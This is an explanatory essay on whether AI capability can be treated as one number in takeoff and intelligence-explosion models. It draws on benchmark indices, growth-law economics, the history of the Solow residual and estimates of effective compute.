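# Can AI capability be measured as one quantity in takeoff models?

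## What takeoff models need from a measure of capability

A takeoff model describes how fast the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) grows once AI contributes to its own development. Economists and AI forecasters use such models to work out whether automating AI research would make progress speed up, hold steady or fade. Most of the models represent the state of AI at any moment as a scalar, a single number rather than a list of numbers for separate skills, and use it in an equation to forecast dates. But AI capability has no agreed unit, and the same AI models can look very different depending on the measure used.

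Two widely used charts of AI capability show different patterns of growth. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, found that the best score rose roughly linearly from September 2024 to mid-2026, at 14 points a year. The other chart plots the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has even odds of success, and it has grown exponentially. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts its doubling time at about seven months at first and about three months since 2024.

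The ECI is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, which is why one chart suggests steady progress and the other suggests something close to a runaway. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 14/5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The line that Epoch AI fitted to the best models rises from about 137 in September 2024 to about 162 in June 2026. Those 25 points correspond to five doublings, or a roughly thirtyfold increase in task length. In a study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI took the natural logarithm of the time horizon to put it on an approximately linear scale.

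The estimate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon is less certain than the logarithmic relation. If the horizon has lately doubled every three months, a gain of 14 points a year works out to 3.5 points per doubling. Earlier models, which did not yet reason at length before answering, gained 6 points a year while the horizon doubled every seven months, which also works out to 3.5. The periods behind these figures do not match exactly, so the agreement may be partly luck.

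A takeoff model needs a number that predicts how much AI research an AI system can do. Finding one doesn't require knowing which chart shows the true shape of AI progress, a question that may have no answer.

### The feedback loop

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that this argument assumes the step can repeat: the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. In this feedback loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.

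Good's argument describes each machine only as "better" than the last. It doesn't specify how much better, or how long each machine takes to build. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the machines could improve forever without passing a modest ceiling.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Once the system does most of its own design work, optimization power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but slows if recalcitrance rises quickly enough.

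The phrase "each unit of improvement" doesn't specify a unit, and whether AI is getting easier to improve depends on which unit is used. Suppose that every 5 ECI points take the same effort, so that recalcitrance is constant on the ECI scale, and that 5 points always double the time horizon. The effort that raises the horizon from one hour to two will, four doublings later, raise it from 16 hours to 32. The gain is then 16 hours instead of one, so recalcitrance measured in hours has fallen by a factor of 16, even though the models, laboratories and effort are the same in both descriptions.

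More recent work replaces "intelligence" with something closer to a headcount. Chan and colleagues split the loop into two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then produces better AI systems. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If a software improvement halves the computation per token, the same chips support twice as many researchers.

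### The growth law

Most of these models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. Write A for the level of software and S for research input. Then

(dA/dt)/A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, such as 10% a month. On the right, the constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how progress depends on the number of researchers working at the same time. Doubling the researchers doubles progress if λ = 1, but adds less if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With β = 0.5, a team that has quadrupled A can sustain only half its former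 growth rate.

The two exponents combine into one number, the returns to research, r = λ/β. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time shows that A^β grows in step with the running total of S^λ. If research input S grows exponentially, that total eventually grows in proportion to S^λ itself, so A becomes proportional to S^(λ/β). Cumulative research input then doubles in the same time as S, and each doubling brings r doublings of A. Erdil and colleagues note that when little data exists, researchers often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input.

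Up to this point S could be human researchers. To close the loop, suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many automated researchers, so in suitable units S = A. Substituting gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. At r = 1 the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though the research workforce keeps expanding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the same threshold.

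With this kind of acceleration, each doubling of A takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of existing estimates, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Because the durations shrink by a constant ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and A reaches infinity on a definite date in the model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something missing from the equation, such as a physical limit, has to slow the growth before that date.

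### What relabelling changes

The ECI and the time horizon may be the same quantity expressed on different scales, and the choice between them cannot by itself change a forecast.

In an invented example, θ is 0.1 a month, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2, and A starts at 1. If S = A, then A = 1/(1 − t/20)² after t months. Three future systems, P, Q and R, have A equal to 4, 16 and 64. One forecaster records A itself, another its square root, and a third its base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings.

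| System | A | √A | log₂ A | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 2 | month 10 |
| Q | 16 | 4 | 4 | month 15 |
| R | 64 | 8 | 6 | month 17.5 |

The three curves have different shapes, but system Q arrives in month 15 on all of them. Ord's method for computing arrival times shows why this holds in general. The time to reach a given level is the sum of the times for many small gains, and the time for each gain is its size divided by the current speed. Relabelling multiplies the size of each gain and the speed at that point by the same factor, so the factor cancels. This works for powers of A, for its logarithm, and for any other smooth relabelling that keeps the systems in the same order.

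Relabelling does change how growth is described. Ord discusses a law, dA/dt = A·log A, under which A grows faster than any exponential while log A grows as an ordinary exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion by a growth rate of A that keeps rising as A rises. By that definition, Ord's law yields an explosion if the modeller uses A as the measure, but not if the modeller uses log A. The paper also mentions a second possible definition, on which A becomes infinite in finite time. This definition depends less on the choice of scale, because if A goes to infinity in month 20, so do its square root and its logarithm. Only a scale with an upper limit, like a percentage score, would hide the explosion.

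### Where the error enters

A forecast goes wrong when someone estimates a rate on one scale and uses it in an equation written for another. This mistake is especially likely with the returns to research, r, because its value depends on the scale.

Let B = A^k. Rewriting the growth law in terms of B gives

(dB/dt)/B = kθ · S^λ · B^(−β/k)

On the new scale, the exponent β becomes β/k and λ stays the same, so the returns to research are kr. In the invented example r was 2, so a forecaster who records √A, for which k = 0.5, will find r = 1 from the same history without any mistake in the data or the fitting.

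The forecaster goes wrong at the next step if they recall that r = 1 is the borderline and conclude that AI progress will hold a constant pace. r = 1 is the borderline only when research input equals the recorded quantity, and here it equals the square of that quantity. Setting S = B instead of S = B² produces exponential growth at 5% a month, and system R arrives after about 42 months instead of 17.5. A forecaster who records A² and sets S = B errs in the other direction. They measure returns of 4, and their forecast reaches infinity before the end of month 7 instead of at month 20, the correct date.

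Suppose research input rises as S = A^m, where m is the number of doublings of research input that come with each doubling of A. The condition for acceleration is then r·m > 1. We can estimate r from history, but not m, which requires knowing what AI systems at each level of A contribute to research.

Chan and colleagues write that A should in principle cover both efficiency (doing the same tasks with less computation or data) and capability (doing tasks that earlier systems could not do, or doing them better), but that it is unclear how the two should trade off. If progress only made systems cheaper to run, the automated workforce would grow in proportion to A, and m would be 1. But existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level, and better training efficiency yields more capable systems rather than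 more of them. To get m = 1 in this case too, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

The assumption could fail in either direction. A tenfold gain in training efficiency might produce a system that is only slightly better at research, so m would be below 1. Chan and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. A gain in capability would then be worth more than under the proportional rule.

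Some modellers let A stand for running efficiency alone, which, as Ord observes, sidesteps the "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence". The result is a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which AI researchers multiply without getting any smarter. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI developers can always work on intelligence as well, and presumably will when that is more productive. That seems right, but the model leaves out the more interesting half of Good's idea, the growth in intelligence itself.

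The same issue arises in using the ECI. Erdil and colleagues discuss how to choose between a measured quantity X, its logarithm and its exponential when it is unclear which should serve as A. Their rule is that the law suits a quantity that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. If research input has been growing exponentially, the ECI fails this test because it has risen linearly. Any exponential of the ECI passes, whether it doubles every 5, 10 or 20 points, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

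Suppose that research input has doubled once a year while the ECI rose by 14 points a year. If A doubles every 5 points, it has doubled 2.8 times a year and r is 2.8. If A doubles every 10 points, r is 1.4, and if it doubles every 20, r is 0.7. For the loop with S = A, A should be scaled so that it doubles when the research labour that AI can supply doubles. The ECI chart doesn't show how many points that takes. On these made-up figures, full automation leads to acceleration if it takes fewer than 14 points and to a slowdown if it takes more.

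### Kinds of scale, and three questions to ask of any measure

Measurement theory classifies scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but the gap could be a second or an hour. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C, though 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as weight or length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

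The growth law uses percentages and powers of A, which require a ratio scale. The ECI is at best an interval scale. Epoch AI set it by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. For a model at 150, a gain of 14 points is a rise of 9%. Had Epoch AI chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same gain would be a rise of 28%, with no change in any model. The time horizon has a true zero, so it is a ratio scale for task length, but a model with twice the horizon may not do twice the research.

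Any candidate measure raises three questions. The first is whether different reasonable measures rank the same systems in the same order. The discussion of relabelling above assumes that they do, since relabelling cannot change a ranking. But reasonable measures can easily disagree. If one system does familiar tasks at a tenth of the cost and another does a few tasks that no system could do before, it is not obvious which is ahead. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own domain. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem with software efficiency, where one innovation may save far more computation on large applications than on small ones. If the rankings differ widely, there may be no single A to put in the equation.

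The units question is whether one step on the scale represents the same amount everywhere. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Equal steps matter because takeoff forecasts concern scores above that of today's best model, and extending a trend to those scores assumes that a step there is like the steps already observed. A forecaster who knew how much research a system could do at every score would not need equal steps.

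The link question is whether the number predicts research output, the quantity that the feedback loop uses, by a stable rule. This is the question about m, with the added requirement that m stay constant. A perfectly straight ECI line would not guarantee that. In the illustration above, suppose that AI research labour doubles with every 10 points up to a score of 170 and with every 20 points after that, perhaps because extra benchmark skill helps less with the remaining research tasks. The returns to research then drop from 1.4 to 0.7 as the score passes 170. AI progress goes from speeding up to slowing down, a change that no one could have predicted from the earlier scores.

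## Economic productivity as a residual

The A in the growth law comes from economics, where it measures the technology of a whole country. Technology, like AI capability, has no natural unit, so economists measure it indirectly. They subtract the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output and attribute the rest to better technology. AI researchers now measure progress in algorithms by a similar subtraction.

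The leftover is called the Solow residual, or total factor productivity. The economist Robert Solow gave it its standard form in 1957, though *The Discovery of the Residual* (Griliches, 1995) traces the idea back to work from 1937.

### Solow's subtraction

Solow began with an aggregate production function, an equation that treats a whole economy as if it were one large firm:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is hours of labour. A multiplies everything, so if A rises by 10%, the same capital and labour produce 10% more. Write g for a growth rate. Over a short period,

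g_Y = g_A + e_K · g_K + e_L · g_L

The elasticity e_K is the percentage gain in output from 1% more capital, and e_L is the same for labour.

National statistics cover the growth of output, capital and labour, but nobody can look up the elasticities. Solow inferred them from incomes. Suppose that firms compete, and that they keep hiring machines until the last one adds to output exactly what it costs to hire. Call that amount R. The owners of all K machines then earn R·K, which is a share R·K/Y of national income. One percent more capital would add 0.01·R·K to output, which is R·K/Y percent of Y, so the income share and the elasticity are the same number. The argument for labour is identical. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, the two shares add up to one. Putting the shares s_K and s_L in place of the elasticities gives

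g_A = g_Y − s_K · g_K − s_L · g_L

Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and that capital receives a third of national income and labour two thirds. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves a residual of 1.33 points. That is 44% of the growth in output but two thirds of the growth in output per hour, which is 2% a year. Whether "technology explains most of growth" therefore depends on whether growth means output or output per hour. If the statisticians had missed some new machines and capital had really grown by 4%, the residual would be 1 point.

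Solow applied the method to the private non-farm economy of the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour roughly doubled, from 62.3 to 127.5 cents at constant prices, and his index of A rose from 1 to 1.809. Dividing 127.5 by 1.809 gives 70.5 cents, roughly what workers would have produced per hour with the capital they had in 1949 and the technology of 1909. Extra capital therefore accounts for about 8 of the 65 cents gained. Solow attributed the other 87.5% to technical change, which he used as "a shorthand expression for any kind of shift in the production function". His estimate would therefore include the effects of better schooling and any errors in the capital figures.

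On paper, the resulting index is the ratio scale that the growth law needs. Whether it measures technology is a harder matter.

### A measure of ignorance

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had found an equally lopsided result a year earlier, over a longer period. Between 1869–78 and 1944–53, American output per head roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head fell by 6%, because a shorter working week outweighed the growth in the share of people with jobs. Capital per head about tripled. Abramovitz weighted labour and capital three to one, their approximate shares of income, and found that total input per head had risen by only 14%, which implies that output per unit of input rose by some 250%.

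Since economists knew little about what makes productivity rise, Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth". The phrase, often repeated as a joke about economists, had a research programme behind it. Abramovitz gave reasons to think that the figure was too large. A bigger economy may produce more per unit of input simply because it is bigger. The workforce had fewer teenagers and old men, and people probably worked harder per hour. The usual definition of capital also leaves out spending on health, education and research, which all raise future output. Even after correcting for such things, he expected "a huge area" to remain.

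The 14% rise in inputs depends on the prices used to value capital and labour, which here are their relative prices in the 1920s. At the prices of the 1870s, when capital was more expensive relative to labour, the same machines and hours give a rise of 44%, and the gain in productivity falls from 250% to 175%. Abramovitz regarded this as a minor matter because productivity dominates either way, and that seems right if the question is what caused most of the growth. But the change of prices alone roughly tripled the measured growth of inputs.

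### An attempt to make the residual vanish

If the residual measures ignorance, better data should shrink it. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, tested an extreme version of this idea, that measuring inputs and output correctly would leave almost no residual. They took figures for the private American economy from 1945 to 1965, when output grew by about 3.5% a year, and corrected them one step at a time.

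| Figures after each correction | Growth of inputs, % a year | Residual, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Index formula | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Prices of investment goods | 2.19 | 1.41 |
| Hours of use | 2.57 | 0.96 |
| Types of capital | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| Types of labour | 3.47 | 0.10 |

The correction to prices changed how spending on buildings and machines was converted into quantities. For most structures, the official price index followed the cost of wages and materials. If builders become more efficient, such an index rises faster than the price of a finished building, and statisticians undercount the buildings. The next correction allowed for machines running more hours a day. Jorgenson and Griliches then combined types of capital by weighting each by its annual rental cost instead of its purchase price. A machine that wears out in ten years has to earn back its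 price much faster than a plot of land does, so a dollar's worth of machinery supplies more services each year than a dollar's worth of land. They also counted an hour worked by better-educated people as more labour input, in proportion to pay. In 1959, men with four years of college earned about three times as much as men with four years of schooling or less.

By the last row, inputs account for 96.7% of growth, up from 52.4% at the start. Jorgenson and Griliches concluded that people accumulate new knowledge by paying for it, as they do any other capital, so it belongs among the inputs. They did not conclude that new knowledge is unimportant.

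Edward Denison of the Brookings Institution replied in 1969 with *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*. He estimated the residual at 1.37 points a year for 1950 to 1962, and he itemized the gap between that figure and Jorgenson and Griliches's. Part of the gap came from the choice of years. The end of wartime price controls had distorted output figures just after 1945, and Jorgenson and Griliches's method yields 0.30 for 1950 to 1962 instead of 0.10. Differences in the definition of output canceled out. The adjustment for hours of use was by far the largest remaining item, at 0.58 points.

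Jorgenson and Griliches had data on the running hours of electric motors in factories. Denison estimated that the machinery these motors drove made up at most 1.4% of all inputs to the economy, so running it longer could explain perhaps 0.03 percentage points of annual growth. Jorgenson and Griliches reached 0.58 points by assuming that the use of all capital and land, including houses, office furniture and farmland, had risen at the same rate. Denison questioned how this could apply to farmland when the seasons had not changed. The assumption was also inconsistent with their output figures, because official statistics do not record more housing when people spend more time at home.

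The two conceded most of the adjustment in response to this criticism. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, recalls that this reduced the share of growth they could explain from 94% to 43%. The 1967 article gives the first figure as 96.7%, and such shares vary considerably with the years chosen. When the period starts in 1953 instead of 1945, the uncorrected inputs explain 37.3% of growth and the corrected ones 79.2%. Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, an official history from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, describes the two sides as moving closer together by 1972, although they still disagreed about capital.

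Griliches still wanted to explain productivity rather than merely measure it, but he came to doubt that a smaller residual always meant success. In the 1970s many industries invested heavily without getting a comparable rise in output. The usual accounting then attributed more of growth to capital, which shrank the residual but made the slowdown harder to explain. Year-to-year changes in the residual are an even worse guide to technology. Measured productivity fell during the mid-1970s recession because firms were paying for workers and machines they weren't fully using. As Griliches points out, the American economy did not "forget" four percent of its technology between 1974 and 1975.

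Output is also measured with error. The essay *Total Factor Productivity* discusses two complaints about the statistics. One is that they miss improvements in product quality, which would make measured growth too low, and the other is that they miss the environmental harm from growth, which would make it too high.

For someone who needs an A for a growth model, the choice of estimate may not matter much for ranking periods, but it does matter for amounts. Between 1950–55 and 1955–62, Jorgenson and Griliches's estimate of A's annual growth falls from 0.42% to 0.22%, and Denison's falls from 1.93% to 0.97%. Both roughly halve, though Denison attributed much of the decline to weaker demand and got 1.54% and 1.31% after correcting for it. Denison's uncorrected figures are more than four times as large as Jorgenson and Griliches's. If research input grew by 4% a year throughout, a made-up figure,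 dividing the growth of A by it gives returns to research for 1950–62 of about 0.34 on Denison's estimate and 0.075 on Jorgenson and Griliches's.

### Whether capital has an amount

Denison and his opponents agreed that there was an amount of capital to count, but disagreed about how to count it. Economists at Cambridge in England, led by Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, denied that such an amount existed. Their main opponents, Paul Samuelson and Solow, worked at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the dispute became known as the Cambridge capital controversy.

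An economy's capital consists of lathes, lorries, warehouses and half-finished goods. These can only be added together in money, so K has to be a value. But the value of a machine depends on the interest rate, because buyers discount its future earnings and its makers had to finance its construction. The critics objected that the production function uses the amount of capital to help determine the return on capital, when the return must be known before the amount can be calculated.

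Defenders of the production function hoped that this was a technicality. Even if the value of capital shifts with prices, a lower interest rate might always lead firms to choose methods that use more of it, and K could then at least rank methods of production in order. A small example that Samuelson published in 1966 rules this out as a general law. There are two ways to make a batch of champagne. Technique A needs 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique B needs 2 units of labour three periods before, and another 6 units one period before. Firms have to pay interest on wages from the day they pay them. With an interest rate of i per period and a wage of 1, the costs are

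Technique A: 7(1 + i)²

Technique B: 2(1 + i)³ + 6(1 + i)

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

At zero interest, A is cheaper because it uses less labour in total. As the rate rises, A becomes more expensive than B because interest accrues for two periods on all seven units of A's labour, but for only one period on most of B's. At very high rates, three periods of compound interest on B's earliest two units outweigh everything else, and A is cheaper again. This return to an abandoned technique is called reswitching. The switching rates look implausibly high only because the period is long. If one period lasts ten years, the two switches come at about 4.1% and 7.2% a year.

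The defenders' rule, that a lower interest rate moves firms to the technique with more capital, fails if each technique is assigned a fixed amount of capital. When the rate falls through 100%, firms switch from A to B, so under the rule B must have more capital. When it falls through 50%, they switch back to A, so A must have more. The rule also fails if capital is measured by its money value. Suppose the economy finishes one batch every period. At the 100% rate, just after firms have paid the period's wages, the unfinished goods in the pipeline are worth 21 units under A and 20 under B, so a slight fall in the rate moves the economy to the technique with less capital.

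Samuelson used his example to concede that, contrary to the older view, lower interest rates do not always lead to more capital-intensive production. A year earlier David Levhari, then a young economist at MIT, had published a supposed proof that reswitching could not happen in an economy as a whole. Luigi Pasinetti and others found counterexamples, and Levhari and Samuelson withdrew the theorem in 1966.

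Most economists kept using K anyway. Their defence is that reswitching is possible but rare, so a fall in the interest rate will nearly always have the expected effect. In 2006, Zonghie Han and Bertram Schefold found some evidence for this. They built techniques from the input–output tables of industrial countries, which record what each industry buys from the others, and found a single case of reswitching among several hundred comparisons. This supports using K as a workable approximation. It gives less support to the idea that K is a physical quantity like tonnage, because the value of an unchanged stock of machines still changes with the interest rate even where no reswitching occurs. Different kinds of capital add up to one quantity only under very strict formal conditions.

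### The humbug production function

One natural reply to these worries is that the production function fits the data. After removing the effect of A, Solow fitted smooth curves relating output per hour to capital per hour, with correlations above 0.99. One was the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a), in which the exponents are constant elasticities.

In 1974 the economist Anwar Shaikh argued that a fit like this can come from bookkeeping alone. National accounts divide all income between labour and capital, so that

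Y = w·L + R·K

where w is the hourly wage and R is now simply profit per unit of capital. This holds in any economy, competitive or not, because profit is whatever remains after wages. In terms of growth rates, it becomes

g_Y − s_K · g_K − s_L · g_L = s_L · g_w + s_K · g_R

The left side is Solow's residual, and the right side is a weighted average of the growth in the hourly wage and the growth in the profit rate. In the worked example above, constant shares mean that total wages and total profits both grow at 3%, like output. Hours grow by 1%, so the hourly wage grows by 2%. Capital grows by 3%, so the profit rate doesn't change. The weighted average is two thirds of 2%, or 1.33%, the same residual as before. Jorgenson and Griliches had already noted that one can compute the residual from prices just as well as from quantities.

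Shaikh also pointed out that if the income shares are constant too, adding up these growth rates over the years produces exactly a Cobb–Douglas function, with a mixture of w and R in place of technology. To illustrate this, he invented data for an economy that spell the word HUMBUG when output per worker is plotted against capital per worker. With income shares like those in Solow's article, Solow's procedure fitted a Cobb–Douglas function to these data almost perfectly.

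In his reply the same year, Solow said Shaikh had mistaken the purpose of the exercise, which was "in no sense a test of aggregate production functions". The exercise assumes that a production function and competitive pricing exist, and works out what the data then imply about A. Solow also ran a more usual test on the HUMBUG data, a regression in which technology grows at a steady rate, and found almost no relation between capital and output. Real data could fail such a test, so passing it would be informative. Shaikh later replied that the poor fit came from assuming a steady rate, and that with a more flexible time trend the regression fits the HUMBUG data well again.

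Solow seems to be right about the purpose of his 1957 article. But if the calculation assumes the production function, as his reply says, then the good fit cannot also be evidence that A measures technology. That evidence has to come from elsewhere. Griliches drew a similar lesson and used separate statistical estimates of how much education and research add to output, instead of inferring their effects from income shares.

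### What economists still use it for

Statistical agencies, including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, still publish the residual, mainly to separate growth that comes from adding inputs from growth that comes from using them better. In 1995 Alwyn Young estimated that Singapore's output had grown by 8.7% a year between 1966 and 1990, but its residual by only about 0.2%. If that is roughly correct, most of Singapore's growth came from investment, schooling and a rising share of people in work, none of which can keep rising that fast indefinitely. Output per hour alone would not have shown this. Such comparisons can be useful even when the residual is measured poorly, provided that the errors are similar in the places or periods compared.

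Economists also use the residual as a list of things to explain, as Abramovitz intended. In his view, the "chief excuse" for the calculation was to pose the problem of growth as clearly as possible. Charles Jones, whose equation takeoff models borrow, splits the residual into the stock of knowledge and a second factor called M. *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth*, a commentary from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that M could stand for "misallocation" or for the "measure of our ignorance". One example of a change in M is the decline of discrimination in the United States. When employers stopped keeping women and black workers out of higher-level jobs, the country made better use of their abilities, and output rose without requiring new inventions.

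Such gains raise measured A without any research, and they run out once the barriers are gone. Economists who estimate the returns to research for whole economies still use the residual as A, mainly because no other measure covers every industry in a single growth rate. They average over decades to reduce the effect of recessions and idle factories, but averaging cannot remove a steady contribution from M. If a third of the long-run growth in A came from better allocation, the estimated returns to research would be 50% too high.

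## Effective compute, the residual of AI progress

To measure progress in AI algorithms, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much computation it took to train a model to that level in different years. When later models need less, researchers attribute the reduction to better algorithms. Like the Solow residual, this figure includes anything else that improved the results, because computation is the only input the researchers count.

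That input is training computation, or compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Effective compute is the number of FLOP a developer used, multiplied by the estimated gain in efficiency since some base year.

Suppose that training a model to reach a certain test score takes 10^24 FLOP in 2023 but only 10^23 in 2025. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. Suppose the largest training run also grows from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period. Matching the largest 2025 run with 2023 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so effective compute has grown 250-fold. That is about eight doublings, of which 4.6 come from more computation and 3.3 from better algorithms.

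These growth rates are realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold, or 10- to 30-fold combined. But nobody in the example trained a 2023-style model with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the last step of the calculation assumes that a saving measured at one size holds at a much larger one.

### The first long series

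Two models from different years rarely reach exactly the same performance, so a long series needs a statistical model to fill the gaps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text in its training:

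L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP. To account for better algorithms, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word count for a fixed percentage more each year, and estimated the percentages that fitted best.

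"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. The trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

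Ho and colleagues warned that no models in their data directly showed a 22,000-fold gain. They also tried versions in which better algorithms change the exponents p and q, so that the saving depends on model size. These fitted almost as well as the version they chose, so the published data on models were not enough to determine whether one multiplier holds at every size.

Another assumption was that all developers had equally good software on any given date. Anson Ho discusses this assumption in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), where he reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

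### Davidson's compute-centric model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used effective compute as the single axis of a full takeoff model a year before that series appeared. It defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. In the model, training an AI that can automate a given share of tasks takes a set amount of effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, this would be 10^32 FLOP for the first 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them. Better software only lowers the number of physical FLOP needed to match 10^36 FLOP used with 2020 algorithms.

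The two requirements differ by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and takeoff has to cover this gap. The evidence for its size is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might span the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of about two. Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

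Takeoff time is then the gap in effective compute divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Effective compute in the largest training run equals software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of those three factors. With human effort alone, that sum is about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A gap of two would take two or three years, because developers could cover the first order of magnitude quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run.

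The feedback loop shortens takeoff because AI takes over more research tasks as training runs grow. If it takes over half of them, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles research output. In Davidson's full simulation, takeoff lasts about 12 years without this effect and 5 with it. When Davidson drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median was 3 years, and 80% of the results were between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

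The weak point is the step from FLOP to a share of tasks. That step is a guess, and the length of takeoff depends heavily on it.

Later models still use effective compute as the axis of capability but change other parts of the framework. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE, another model of AI automation, set the training requirement by the same method as Davidson. The project's own model keeps effective compute as its main measure of capability but ties it to METR's time horizon. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models only software progress after full automation, leaving out hardware research and rising budgets. Davidson combined the production of capability with its effect on research, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates them. In its model, algorithms and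 training compute produce capability, and how strongly capability then contributes to research has to be estimated separately.

### Estimates since 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a capability score of the kind used in the ECI. They assumed that

score = k · ln(FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from more computation with an unchanged training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which came in several sizes made from one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

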